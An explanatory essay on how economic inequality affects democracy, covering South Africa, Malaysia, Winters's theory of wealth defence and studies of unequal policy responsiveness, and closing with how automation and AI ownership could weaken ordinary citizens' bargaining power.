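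South Africa's interim constitution of 1993 entitled any party with at least 20 of the 400 seats in the National Assembly to a place in the cabinet for up to five years. F. W. de Klerk, the last white president, became a deputy president under Nelson Mandela. White officials received guarantees about their jobs and pensions. Many right-wing Afrikaners wanted Constand Viljoen, a former head of the armed forces, to lead an armed revolt. He took part in the 1994 election instead, after the ANC agreed to discuss an Afrikaner homeland, which was never created.

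De Klerk's party left the government in 1996. The permanent constitution of that year dropped compulsory power sharing, but its protection of property has lasted. The state may take land for redistribution, but it must pay "just and equitable" compensation, which need not be the market price. The government planned to transfer 30% of white-owned farmland within five years, but twenty years later it had transferred less than a third of that amount.

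South Africa's democracy has not broken down, although by Houle's measures it should be in danger. The country ranks near the top for between-group inequality, and inequality among white South Africans is among the lowest within any group in his data. The 2011 census found that white households earned six times as much on average as black ones. South Africa's survival does not count against his main results because the dataset behind them counts a country as a democracy only after the governing party has changed through elections, and the ANC had won every national election. He includes South Africa only in a separate check.

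The guarantees probably mattered most in the first few years, when white officers could still have staged a coup. By the time the guarantees ended, the army had absorbed the ANC's former guerrillas and had a black commander. White South Africans could also sell their property or emigrate, and the government needed their taxes and skills. One case cannot show which of these factors mattered most.

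Democracy survived, but the economic settlement left most of the inequality in place. Social grants reached about 3 million people in the mid-1990s and more than 17 million two decades later. But Aroop Chatterjee, Léo Czajka and Amory Gethin estimate that the richest tenth still owned about 86% of household wealth, with no sign of a decline since apartheid. Some of the new rich are black, so inequality among black South Africans is now high as well. That makes a purely racial conflict over taxes less likely, but an elected leader could still exploit the poverty of the majority. In Rau and Stokes's model, South Africa has the highest risk of democratic erosion in their data. In 2024 the ANC lost its majority, accepted the result and formed a coalition that included the party most white voters support.

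### Malaysia

In 1970, Chinese Malaysians were about a third of the population of peninsular Malaysia, and their households earned more than twice as much as Malay ones. Malays were a little over half of the population and dominated the government and the armed forces, so it was the leaders of the poorer group who could end democracy. Fiji had a similar balance of power in 1987, when indigenous Fijian officers overthrew a government that depended on the votes of Indo-Fijians, who were prominent in business. Leipziger uses Fiji to illustrate how politically dominant groups protect their interests through coups.

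When Malaya became independent in 1957, many Chinese and Indian residents gained citizenship, while Malays kept reserved civil service places and scholarships. The governing coalition of Malay, Chinese and Indian parties lost ground in the May 1969 election, and riots in Kuala Lumpur that month killed 196 people by the official count, most of them Chinese. The government declared an emergency and suspended parliament until 1971.

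The Malaysian government then began a large redistribution programme, the New Economic Policy. It aimed to raise the proportion of company shares owned by Malays and other indigenous people from about 2% to 30% by 1990. According to official figures, it reached 19%. The proportion owned by Chinese Malaysians also rose, from 27% to about 45%, because both groups gained shares from foreign owners, whose proportion fell from 63% to 25%. The economy grew quickly, so the government could make Malays richer without making Chinese Malaysians poorer. This would have been much harder in a country with slow growth or without foreign owners to buy out.

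This came with severe limits on democracy in Malaysia. When parliament returned, it made it a crime to question the special position of the Malays, even in parliamentary debate. The governing coalition drew electoral districts in its own favour, controlled newspaper licences and detained opponents without trial. It did not lose a national election until 2018. Chinese Malaysians kept their property and had ministers in the cabinet, but they had little chance of voting out the government that made the rules.

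The policy also created rich Malays, many of them connected to the ruling party. By 1990 Chinese households earned about 1.7 times as much as Malay households, down from about 2.3 times, and poor Malays had more reason to resent other Malays. A corruption scandal involving the Malay prime minister, Najib Razak, was a major reason the coalition finally lost in 2018.

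## How the wealthy protect their wealth inside a democracy

Like Chinese Malaysians, the very rich in any democracy have property to protect but too few votes to win an election. In the redistributive models, the poor majority therefore sets taxes on the rich, who can escape them only by ending democracy. The political scientist Jeffrey Winters argues that it is cheaper for the rich to leave elections alone and hire people to protect their money from whatever the voters decide.

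### Armies, courts and tax advisers

In *Oligarchy and Democracy* (2011), an essay for The American Interest, Winters defines oligarchs as people whose political power comes from their fortunes. He argues that great fortunes have always attracted threats from the poor, from rulers and from other rich people. Oligarchs may disagree about everything else, but they all want to keep what they have and can afford to pay for its protection, which Winters calls wealth defence.

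For most of history, the rich protected their wealth with castles and private armies or by governing in person. Modern states later took over the protection of property, and in return the rich disarmed and accepted the same laws as everybody else. But a state strong enough to protect a fortune can also tax it. Where property is secure, the rich therefore spend money on lawyers, accountants, lobbyists and think tanks that work to keep their taxes low. Winters calls them the income defence industry. Its clients have at least $2 million to invest, and the richest pay lawyers between $300,000 and $3 million for letters arguing that a doubtful tax scheme is legal.

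Voters rarely resist schemes that protect the wealth of a few, because each voter has little at stake. Suppose a loophole saves one family $30 million a year, and 150 million other taxpayers make up the difference. Each taxpayer loses 20 cents a year, which isn't worth an hour of anyone's time. The family could spend $10 million a year defending the loophole and still save $20 million.

The theory covers only some issues. Winters thinks oligarchs have something close to a veto over threats to large fortunes, but are as divided as everyone else on abortion, immigration and women's rights.

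In his book *Oligarchy*, Winters applies the idea to ancient Rome, medieval Venice, mafia commissions, Indonesia, Singapore and the United States. He puts Singapore and the United States in the same category because strong laws protect property in both, even though Singapore's governing party has never lost an election. In Indonesia, the fall of the dictator Suharto in 1998 brought free elections but left the courts weak, and rich Indonesians then acquired political parties and television stations. So oligarchs need secure property, which they may be able to get with or without democracy.

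### An index of material power

In *Oligarchy in the United States?*, Winters and Page (2009) used data on income and wealth to build several indices of material power. They concluded that the richest 0.1% of Americans might have enough power to dominate policy in certain key areas without holding office, conspiring or spending much time on politics.

Winters's later essay gives figures for an index of this kind. The average American in the bottom 90% scores 1, and someone with ten times that person's income or wealth scores 10. People just above the 90th percentile of income score between 4 and 7. The top tenth of 1% starts at about 125, and the very highest incomes score just over 10,000. Measured by wealth, the richest Americans score 30,000, or 50,000 if home values are excluded.

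The index measures resources, and nobody knows how much influence a given amount of resources brings. Winters himself says that someone with $1 billion to spend on politics may not be a thousand times more powerful than someone with $1 million. In a 2003 article, the political scientists Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder asked why there was so little money in American politics, given how much the government spends. They found that campaign donations had little detectable effect on how legislators voted. This suggests that a fortune buys less in some parts of politics than the index implies, though it does not rule out wealth defence, which consists mostly of tax advice and lobbying.

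### The American income tax

Winters's main evidence is the history of the US income tax. In 1894 Congress taxed only about the richest 0.1% of people. They hired lawyers and won a 5–4 Supreme Court decision against the tax. A constitutional amendment allowed a new tax in 1913, which fell on roughly the top 1%. During the First World War, the top rate rose from 7% to 77%.

Many of the rich then stopped filing tax returns. By 1921 their filings had fallen to 19% of the 1916 level, and to 10% among people with incomes above $1 million. Filings by the affluent, who were less wealthy, rose by about a third between 1916 and 1925. Congress cut the top rate in stages to 25%, shifting more of the burden to the affluent, and the rich began to file again. The affluent were about a hundred times as numerous as the rich and had plenty of education and political skill, so Winters thinks only the difference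 in wealth can explain why the affluent lost.

That probably overstates the case. A severe recession in 1920–21 reduced high incomes, and rich people could legally avoid tax by buying tax-exempt bonds, so not every missing return was an act of defiance. Andrew Mellon, the treasury secretary, also argued that lower rates would bring in more money. But Mellon was one of the richest men in the country, so his support for lower rates is weak evidence against Winters.

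Wealth defence then failed for a generation. The Depression and the Second World War pushed the top income tax rate to 94%, and it stayed above 90% until 1964. Winters says that crises weaken oligarchs, but that the income defence industry, which developed in the 1960s and 1970s, has since made them better able to survive one. By his figures, oligarchs paid about 55% of their income in tax on average in the 1970s, while the 400 Americans with the highest incomes paid 16.5% in 2007. Much of the later figure reflects the 15% rate that Congress had set for capital gains, so influence over the law was probably more important than hidden accounts. Because the theory allows for both 94% and 16.5%, it is of little use for predicting tax rates, but it does explain who is likely to win when nothing forces the government to act.

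### Whose wishes American policy follows

A single tax could be a special case, but the political scientist Martin Gilens studied policy more broadly. He collected 1,779 questions from national surveys between 1981 and 2002, each asking whether people favoured a particular change in federal policy. He estimated support among people at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of income, then checked whether the government made the change within four years. This measures responsiveness, or how closely policy follows what a group wants.

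In *Affluence and Influence* (2012), Gilens found that more support from poor, middle-income or affluent people made a policy change more likely. But on the 723 questions where support among the poor and the affluent differed by more than ten percentage points, support among the affluent still predicted what the government did, while support among the poor did not. When middle-income people disagreed with the affluent, they did no better than the poor.

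Gilens and Page, in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), added the positions of 43 powerful interest groups and industries. They measured the balance between the two sides as:

Alignment = ln(F + 1) − ln(O + 1)

Here F is the number of groups in favour and O the number opposed, with mild positions counting half. Because of the logarithm, the second group to join a side changes the score more than the eleventh. If five groups strongly oppose a change and none favours it, the score is −1.79.

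| | Estimated effect when tested alone | Estimated effect when tested together | Chance of adoption, from low to high support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 | About 30% throughout |
| Affluent citizens | 0.81 | 0.76 | 18% to 45% |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 | 16% to 47% |

The opinions of average citizens add almost nothing once the model includes what affluent people and interest groups want, although average citizens seem to have plenty of influence when tested alone. Business groups as a whole had nearly twice the effect of membership groups such as unions, mainly because about twice as many of them took part in each dispute. All the measures together explain only about 7% of the variation in outcomes, so the model leaves out most of what determines whether a proposal is adopted.

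Even when 80% of the public wanted a change, it happened only about 43% of the time, partly because American institutions make any change difficult.

The affluent people in this research are not Winters's oligarchs, since a household at the 90th percentile had an income of about $146,000 in 2012. Although the data contain no direct information about multimillionaires, Gilens and Page argue that the very rich hold similar but stronger views. They cite a survey in which the opinions of the top 2% were much closer to those of the top 10% than to those of the average respondent. If they are right, the wealthy have even more influence than the two estimate.

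Larry Bartels's *Unequal Democracy* (2008) had reported a similar pattern in Congress. Between 1989 and 1994, senators' votes followed the views of affluent constituents most closely, those of the middle class less closely, and those of the poor not at all. Yosef Bhatti and Robert Erikson repeated the analysis with two larger surveys and did not find this difference between income groups.

### How often the middle class loses

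Affluent and middle-income Americans usually want the same policies. J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that majorities of the two groups took opposite sides on only about one in ten of the policy changes in Gilens's survey questions. In those cases, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and middle-income Americans 47%.

These percentages may make the two sides look slightly more equal than they are, because a group also wins when a change it opposes fails, and most changes fail. Suppose each group asks for change in half of the disputes. The 53–47 split would result if the government adopted 30% of the changes that only the affluent wanted and 24% of those that only the middle class wanted. The affluent would then be a quarter more likely to get a new policy they wanted, which is a real advantage but far from complete control.

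In *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"*, a reply to the political scientist Peter Enns, Gilens argues that getting what you want is different from having influence. He says he has always accepted that average citizens often get the policies they favour, but they may get them only because richer people favour them too. He and Page add that the two groups disagree on important subjects, including taxes, trade and the regulation of business.

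Because the groups agree so closely, it is also hard to tell which group's preferences influence policy. Bashir (2015) used simulated data to argue that Gilens and Page's model tends to underestimate the influence of the middle class. Gilens replied that the simulated data did not match the real data.

### Two explanations for the same numbers

In a newer and more damaging criticism, *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (Enns, 2026) argues that Gilens created a misleading pattern by keeping only the questions on which the groups differed. This is a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that exists within each of two sets of cases disappears when the sets are combined.

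Four invented types of proposal show how this can happen.

| | Support among the poor | Support among the affluent | Share adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The affluent like it more | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| The affluent like it more | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| The poor like it more | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| The poor like it more | 70% | 50% | 40% |

If there are as many proposals of one type as of another, support among the poor seems not to matter. The government adopts 40% of proposals whether 30%, 50% or 70% of the poor support them. As support among the affluent rises from 30% to 70%, the adoption rate rises from 30% to 50%. Gilens would conclude that policy follows only the preferences of the affluent.

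But within each half of the table, proposals with more support among the poor do better. All four rows also fit exactly with a government that gives both groups equal weight, if proposals the affluent like more have a ten-point head start for some other reason.

Enns concludes that Gilens's data cannot establish whether policy ignores poor and middle-income Americans or responds to them. He created 1,000 artificial datasets in which the poor and the affluent had equal influence and applied Gilens's method to them. The method typically showed no influence for the poor and a large influence for the affluent, almost the same result as Gilens's own. Enns then tried a corrected method on data in which only one group had influence, and it wrongly showed that both did.

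In *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated to the desires ..."* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman questioned how much Enns's argument changes. Enns accepts that proposals are more likely to become law when the affluent like them more than other people do, which to Gelman sounds close to what most people mean when they say that the rich have more influence.

Enns replies that the head start is not always an advantage. In 1986, 17% of affluent Americans supported a $700 million cut to Medicare, the health programme for older people, compared with 6% of the poor. The cut therefore counts as something the affluent liked more, even though most of them would not have wanted it to pass. Enns also doubts that politicians know or care about the gap between two groups' opinions. He suspects that business groups, the very rich or politicians' own views explain the head start.

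When Enns treated the public as one group, its opinions predicted policy at least as well as the positions of business groups. The claim that average Americans have no influence therefore goes beyond the evidence. But the same data cannot show that influence is equal, and they do not cover the small group that Winters wrote about.

### Countries with less private money in politics

If campaign donations are the main cause of unequal responsiveness, responsiveness should be more equal where parties depend less on private donors. Mathisen, Schakel and colleagues (2023), in *Unequal Responsiveness and Government Partisanship in Northwest Europe*, tested this with nearly 2,000 survey questions from Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden. Compared with the United States, all four countries have less income inequality, stronger unions, and cheaper election campaigns with more public funding.

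They found that policy tilted towards the affluent at least as strongly as in the United States. Across the four countries, the link between a group's support for a policy and its adoption was about half as strong for middle-income people as for the affluent, and about a quarter as strong for the poor. On questions where middle-income and affluent people clearly disagreed, only the views of the affluent seemed to matter. Some of these results come from the kind of comparison Enns criticizes, so the true tilt may be smaller. The surveys also covered different subjects in each country, so exact rankings are unreliable.

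*Economic Inequality and Political Responsiveness* (2021), a broader review by Elkjær and Klitgaard, collected 1,163 estimates from 25 studies and found a similar pattern. Policy followed the preferences of the rich more closely than those of the poor in about two-thirds of comparisons, and more closely than those of the middle class in about 60%. The gap was smaller in the United States than in other developed democracies. It was also no larger for economic policy than for other subjects, although the rich would have most reason to spend money influencing taxes and government spending.

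The most extreme results depended heavily on the method. Researchers had a 59% chance of finding that policy followed the rich and went against the poor when they put several income groups into one model, but only an 8% chance when they tested each group separately.

One possible explanation is that affluent people know more about politics. Mads Elkjær and Torben Iversen suggest that if unemployment rises and more spending is needed, better-informed people ask for it sooner. In surveys, the government will then appear to follow the affluent, even if it is aiming at the level of spending the middle class prefers. They found that in 21 democracies, short-term changes in social spending followed the preferences of the rich, while its long-run level followed those of the middle class.

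This could also explain how Sweden can seem as biased as the United States and still redistribute much more. Surveys ask about changes to existing policy, and in Sweden those changes start from a large welfare state. Mathisen and colleagues think unions and left-wing parties built that welfare state when policy responded more equally. In their data, left-wing governments before 1998 responded to poor and middle-income people on economic and welfare policy, but later ones were no different from right-wing governments.

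Given these studies, campaign donations are unlikely to be the main reason policy generally favours people with good incomes. The studies do not test wealth defence, because people at the 90th income percentile in Germany or Sweden are not oligarchs either. Very rich people can also influence policy without donating, for example by moving abroad. Sweden abolished its inheritance tax in 2004, under a Social Democratic government, and its wealth tax in 2007. By then the founder of IKEA and the heirs to the packaging company Tetra Pak had long since left the country. But rising house prices had also made both taxes unpopular with middle-class homeowners, so the Swedish case fits wealth defence and ordinary majority rule about equally well.

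### Do satisfied elites leave democracy alone?

If rich people can protect their money inside a democracy, they have less reason to end it. In the redistributive model's earlier example, where the rich receive 60% of all income, the poor choose a tax of 56%, which costs the rich 49% of their income. If the rich spend 5% of their income on wealth defence and get the tax down to 10%, democracy costs them about 13% altogether, and a coup is worthwhile only if it costs less than that.

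In the model, though, successful wealth defence carries the same risk as a strict constitutional limit on taxes. With a tax of only 10%, the poor in this example would be better off after a revolution.

Few researchers have tested whether political influence keeps the rich loyal to democracy. *Political Implications of Economic Inequality* (Baric and Geiger, 2019) points out that early work on inequality and regimes often concentrated on new and emerging democracies. The best evidence comes from the history of conservative parties. In *Conservative Parties and the Birth of Democracy* (2017), Daniel Ziblatt compares Britain with Germany. Britain's Conservatives built a mass organization that could win elections even after most workers had the vote, so landowners and industrialists could accept democracy. German conservatives never built so strong a party. In the 1920s radicals took over the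 one they had, and it helped to undermine the Weimar Republic.

The history of Argentina and Chile gives some support to the same idea. Argentina's conservatives could not win fair national elections after 1912, and they backed the coup of 1930. Chile had strong conservative parties, and its democracy lasted from 1932 until 1973. By the time it ended, Salvador Allende's government had taken over large estates and many companies, and the conservative parties and the courts could no longer protect the owners.

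The high taxes of the postwar decades are evidence against the argument. The United States kept its top rate above 90% for about twenty years, and Sweden's exceeded 80% in the 1970s. The rich paid less than these rates imply, but still far more than they do now, and they did not try to overthrow either democracy. Democracy in wealthy countries therefore seems able to survive without low taxes on the rich. Przeworski and Limongi suggest that rich people in rich countries have too much to lose from a fight, which would explain this better.

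Satisfying the rich also removes only one motive for a coup, and that motive was fairly uncommon in the breakdowns that Haggard and Kaufman studied. Low taxes would not have stopped officers who had their own grievances.

Wealth defence may even make democratic erosion more likely, by adding to the distrust of institutions that leaders who erode democracy exploit. The rich may also not defend the courts and legislature as long as the leader respects their property. Rau and Stokes's finding about the wealth share of the top 1% is consistent with wealth defence contributing to erosion, but they did not measure political influence, so the finding cannot show that wealth defence was the reason.

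### What survival is worth

A country could meet every condition for democracy in a yes-or-no dataset for a century while a few hundred families decided its tax policy. Under the dataset's definition, the country would still count as a complete success for democratic survival.

*Poor and powerless* (Cole, 2018) used V-Dem's expert ratings of political equality in up to 136 countries between 1981 and 2011. One rating measures how much more political power the rich have than the poor, from no more to a virtual monopoly. Another compares the civil liberties of rich and poor people. Political power and civil liberties were both less equal where incomes were less equal, and the effects were often strongest in rich and democratic countries. Cole used a method meant to separate the effect of inequality on political power from the reverse effect. But experts who know that a country is very unequal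 may assume that its rich are in charge, and the method cannot fully correct for that.

Elections still matter a great deal in such a country. Voters can remove a cruel or incompetent leader, and people can criticize the government without going to prison. Majorities can win on the many questions that divide the rich. Acemoglu and colleagues also found higher tax revenue under democracy, which suggests that the vote changes economic policy even where it does not reduce inequality. Winters thinks democracy combined with oligarchy is certainly better than no democracy, but only part of the way to political equality.

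How much ordinary citizens lose when government favors the rich depends on how often the two groups want different things. Middle-income and affluent Americans now agree on most questions, so even a government that listened only to the affluent would give the middle class much of what it wants. That agreement could weaken without any change in the constitution. If affluent people came to rely on private schools, hospitals and guards, they would have less reason to pay for public schools, hospitals and police. Everyone else could still vote, but their votes might not be enough to keep those services funded.

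## What automation does to ordinary citizens' bargaining power

Ordinary people have had bargaining power beyond their votes because employers needed them as workers, governments needed them as soldiers and taxpayers, and both had reason to fear a revolt. AI systems that can do people's jobs and guard property could weaken all these sources of power at once. If a few humans owned those systems, they would have the fortunes that Winters describes and would depend on other people less than any earlier rich class did.

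### Work, soldiers, taxes and revolt

In April 1893 the Belgian parliament refused to give all men the vote, and workers began a general strike. Within about a week, parliament gave every man over 25 a vote, although richer and better-educated men got up to two extra votes. A strike works by stopping production, so owners would lose little from one if machines could do the same work.

Partial automation may give more power to the few people whose jobs still need humans, while everyone else loses influence. Shipping containers eliminated most dock jobs decades ago, but in October 2024 about 45,000 American dockworkers went on strike for three days and won a 62% pay rise over six years.

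Robots may also weaken unions without replacing their members. In *Unions and robots*, Balcázar (2022) presents evidence that unionization and organized labour's political influence fell in the United States between 2004 and 2014 as firms adopted robots. He argues that robots made skilled workers more productive, so they gave up more when they spent time on union activity.

Soldiers and police officers can refuse orders, as the Petrograd garrison did in 1917 when it joined the crowds it was supposed to disperse. The tsar abdicated within days. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) adds that a government cannot badly mistreat the groups from which it recruits its forces. Replacing soldiers and police with obedient machines would remove both limits. Surveillance may matter sooner than robot soldiers. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) cites research showing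 that local governments in China buy facial-recognition systems after unrest, and that these purchases reduce later unrest.

People can also refuse to pay taxes. Millions of Britons did not pay the poll tax of 1990, and the government soon abolished it. If taxes on AI profits paid for most public spending, such a refusal would do the government little harm. Carvalho expects governments to bargain with AI companies instead, which would give the companies influence over what the state funds. Some rich people might escape taxation altogether. In his example, a family that owns a car factory converts it to make robots, which then grow the family's food and do its housework. Since the family no longer sells anything or employs anyone, there are no transactions to tax.

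Revolts depend partly on the other kinds of leverage, because they usually succeed when the economy stops or the army refuses to shoot. Automation could therefore make revolts less likely to succeed, but it could also make them more likely to start, because people without wages have less to lose by joining.

So far, the effects of automation on ordinary citizens' bargaining power are mostly predictions. Police forces and armies still consist mainly of people. According to *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, US employment figures in May 2026 showed little sign that AI was putting people out of work. Recent graduates had higher unemployment than workers overall, but that had been true since late 2018, four years before ChatGPT. Economists in a survey the essay cites expected unemployment of only 6% in 2030 even if AI advanced rapidly. However, job figures can lag well behind AI's capabilities,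 which have grown considerably since May.

### Revolt, war and the vote

If fear of revolt made elites share power, a revolution in one country should have made reform more likely in others. Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, tested this on European countries between 1820 and 1938. They counted the revolutionary events elsewhere in Europe each year, and some versions of their measure gave more weight to nearby events. One additional event was associated with a rise of about two percentage points in the share of men who could vote, and with 75% higher odds of a suffrage reform. The timing of reforms usually fits this explanation too. In March 1848, less than a month after the revolution in Paris, the king of Denmark announced that he was willing to let more people vote.

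New political ideas could have caused both the revolutions and the reforms. To allow for this, Aidt and Jensen also compared countries within the same year, which removes anything that affected all of Europe equally. The effect remained, though it was slightly smaller and less certain. They calculated that unmeasured differences between countries would have to matter at least 2.5 times as much as the measured ones to explain the whole result.

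In the Swing riots of 1830 and 1831, English farm labourers smashed the threshing machines that were taking their winter jobs. Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, counted the riots within 10 km of each of 244 English constituencies. They found that voters who had seen the violence close up were more likely to elect supporters of reform in 1831. So even workers whom employers needed less could frighten voters into backing reform. But the 1832 Reform Act did not give the labourers the vote, and most farm labourers could not vote until 1884.

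Peaceful agitation and mass support for reform also played an important role when members of Parliament voted on the reform bill in March 1831, according to *What motivates an oligarchic elite to democratize?* (Aidt and Franck, 2019). Urban unrest had some influence on members, while rural unrest had none. This is encouraging for people who could organize but could not win a fight, though politicians may have listened to peaceful crowds partly because they feared violent ones.

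Aidt and Jensen also find some evidence that wars triggered reforms. The sociologist Morris Janowitz and the economists Davide Ticchi and Andrea Vindigni have argued that governments gave men political rights because they needed soldiers for mass armies. After Sweden introduced general conscription in 1901, campaigners demanded "one man, one gun, one vote". The United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, when it was drafting 19-year-olds to fight in Vietnam.

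Technology has already made mass armies less useful. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage attribute the growth of these armies to railways, which could move and supply them, and their decline to precise long-range weapons. Many democracies have since ended conscription, and none took the vote away from the men they no longer needed as soldiers. Keeping the vote therefore does not seem to depend on the need for soldiers, although that need may help explain why people gained it.

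### Governments that live on oil

A government with large oil revenues needs few taxpayers, so oil states give some idea of what AI revenue might do. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. Countries that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for income and other differences. Ross suggested that oil money lets rulers keep taxes low, buy support and pay for police and soldiers. It can also make a country rich without moving people into the industrial and service jobs where they might organize.

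Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo reached the opposite conclusion in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They objected that many oil states had been undemocratic for other reasons. Saudi Arabia, for example, was an absolute monarchy before it exported any oil. They followed countries over long periods, in some cases back to 1800, to see whether each became less democratic as its oil income grew. They found no such effect, and in some tests oil was associated with slightly more democracy.

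In a 2014 reply, Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross argued that the effect of oil changed during the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies had kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries, but governments nationalized the industry and began collecting the money themselves. Using Haber and Menaldo's data, Andersen and Ross found that oil did hinder transitions to democracy after about 1980. This fits the theory, which concerns money that reaches the state. But researchers who look for a turning point in a long series have a good chance of finding one, so the post-1980 result is weaker evidence than it would be if Ross had predicted the date.

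Even if Ross is right, oil most clearly helps existing dictatorships last. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. It also kept taxing its citizens heavily, so its government continued to depend on them.

The Gulf monarchies resemble an automated economy more closely. Foreigners, whom their governments can deport, make up almost nine-tenths of the population of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates and do most of the work. Citizens receive public jobs, free health care and other benefits, but they cannot vote their rulers out. In Bahrain, a Sunni royal family rules a mostly Shia population and has recruited many of its police from abroad. When mass protests began in 2011, the security forces stayed loyal and Saudi troops came to support them. The Saudi king also announced about $130 billion in new domestic spending that year, as revolts spread through the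 region. Rulers who hardly need their citizens' work or taxes may still share money with them, partly out of fear, but they share much less power.

### Would the owners share or repress?

Carvalho fears that the owners of AI would share much less than the Gulf monarchs do. Feudal lords were brutal, he says, but they needed peasants to grow their food. Owners with capable AI and robots would not need anyone else's work, so they would have no material interest in public schools, pensions or a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone). He describes this as an extreme outcome rather than the most likely one.

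Kulveit and colleagues think ordinary people could lose their influence even if no elite wanted them to. Companies and governments that keep humans in charge would fall behind those that hand decisions to AI, and politicians would come to rely on systems they could not check. The owners might eventually lose control as well. Carvalho wants stronger competition policy to prevent a few companies from dominating the economy, but competition also drives the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, so the two accounts call for different remedies.

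Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr (2026), in *Automation and Repression*, model the owners' choice mathematically. Unlike Carvalho, they assume that automation makes a successful revolt more likely, because it increases what workers could seize and reduces the wages they would give up. Without taxes or repression, the chance that the owners keep power is:

(1/β) × (labour's share of income / capital's share of income)

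β measures how much people value taking part in a successful revolt. If β is 2 and labour receives 60% of income, the owners have a 75% chance of surviving. If automation cuts labour's share to 40%, their chance falls to 33%.

The owners can respond by limiting automation, taxing themselves to pay for public goods, or using force. Limiting automation reduces their profits. Redistribution becomes more expensive as automation increases, with the tax rate approaching 50%. Repression always costs the same share of output, so it becomes cheaper relative to redistribution. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that the owners eventually choose repression, unless the threat of revolt is weak or repression is very costly.

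The same reasoning applies to a democracy in which workers vote for the highest tax the state can collect. Once the economy is almost fully automated, the owners prefer a coup if that tax rate is higher than:

1 − (1 − χ)(1 − R)

In one numerical example, the cost of repression (R) is 65% of output and its chance of failure (χ) is 5%, so democracy would be safe at tax rates up to 67%. If AI surveillance reduced R to 20%, the limit would fall to 24%. Many rich democracies already collect more than 24% of national income in taxes.

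The model treats the owners as a single group that can organize a coup, and it leaves out lobbying. Owners who could keep their taxes low through wealth defence would have less reason to attempt a coup. *AI's economic peril to democracy* (Bell and Korinek, 2024) describes a gradual decline that can happen without one. Inequality gives the rich more influence and makes the public more discontented, and the weakened democracy then does less to reduce inequality. Bell and Korinek think governments can still prevent this by strengthening unions, ending tax rules that favour machines over workers and limiting the political influence of money.

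### Owners who need customers

Owners might also want to share because they need people to buy what they sell. *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy* (Saint-Paul, 2025) examines this argument in a model where AI replaces all skilled workers and everyone else earns the same low wage. People in the model buy necessities first, then luxuries if they have money left.

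Suppose each good sells for 1, each costs its owner 0.5 to produce, and each worker earns 10. Without taxes, each worker buys ten goods and the owners make a profit of 5 per worker. If the government takes half of the profits and gives it to the workers, each worker can afford about 13 goods, but the owners' profit falls to 3.3 per worker. The owner who makes the twelfth good gains customers, but the owners who make the first ten lose half of their profit because they already had all the customers they could get.

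The result depends on how the owners settle their disagreement. If an owner who sells luxuries decides, the workers may get a basic income. That owner might even restrict AI if the state cannot collect enough tax to fund it. But if the owners compete by paying politicians, the sellers of necessities have more to spend and redistribution falls to zero. The example also depends on workers earning something. If wages disappeared, the owners as a group could only earn back money they had first given away. Their need for customers would therefore protect people only weakly if wages disappeared, which is when people would need protection most.

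### Votes, rival owners and abundance

People in democracies already have the vote, and taking it away may be difficult. In *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy* (2021), Boix thinks a complete collapse of democracy is unlikely in rich countries even with full automation, mainly because politicians who want to win elections have to respond when many voters lose their jobs. He is more pessimistic about poorer countries, which have less money to respond with and may lose factories to automated plants abroad. He wrote the chapter more than a year before ChatGPT, for a handbook published in 2024.

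Voters could respond to automation through taxes. In the model in *Optimal taxes and basic income during an episode of automation* (Atolia, Holland and Kreamer), a majority of workers chooses to tax capital more heavily than labour in the long run and uses the money for a partial basic income. Voters could also slow automation down. *Towards a Political Economy of Automation* (Jacobs and Zamparelli, 2025) finds that when wealth is more concentrated than earnings, a majority would choose less automation than would maximize output. If political influence depended on wealth instead, the country might automate too much. Retired people show that a group can benefit from elections without working or fighting, although younger voters support pensions partly because they expect to receive them.

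The vote can still lose its value. Boix notes that the richest 0.01% of American households provided 40% of federal campaign donations in 2012, compared with 10–15% until the early 1990s. Governments have also taken the vote away from large groups. The number of registered Black voters in Louisiana fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 1,300 in 1904, after the state adopted a new constitution designed to exclude them.

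Louisiana's planters still depended on Black workers, but being needed did not protect those workers' votes. The landlords Moore describes resisted democracy because they needed cheap labour. The most pessimistic accounts tend to overlook that automation would remove this reason for keeping people powerless, although elites would still fear being taxed.

Ordinary people might also benefit from competition among the owners. Carvalho considers a future in which almost anyone can run advanced AI cheaply, which seemed more likely after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. Ownership could then spread widely, and no company could punish its critics by cutting off their access. But he thinks a few companies might still dominate the products built on cheap AI. Rival owners might also want courts and elections to protect them from each other, as elite-competition theory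 predicts. In that theory, the newly rich support giving everyone the vote when they need the masses as allies. If machines did the fighting, ordinary people would have less to offer as allies, though their votes would still be useful where elections mattered.

The most hopeful reply is that AI could produce so much that sharing would cost the owners very little. Suppose wages are 60 out of a national income of 100, and AI raises national income to 1,000 while eliminating wages. Replacing all the lost wages would take only 6% of the new total. Boix adds that very rich people should mind taxes less, much as Przeworski and Limongi argued about rich countries.

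Whether 6% would be enough depends on what people compare it with. Someone who only wants their old standard of living back might accept it. But in Acemoglu and colleagues' model, a revolt becomes more tempting as the owners' income grows, so growth alone doesn't reduce what the owners must give up to prevent one.

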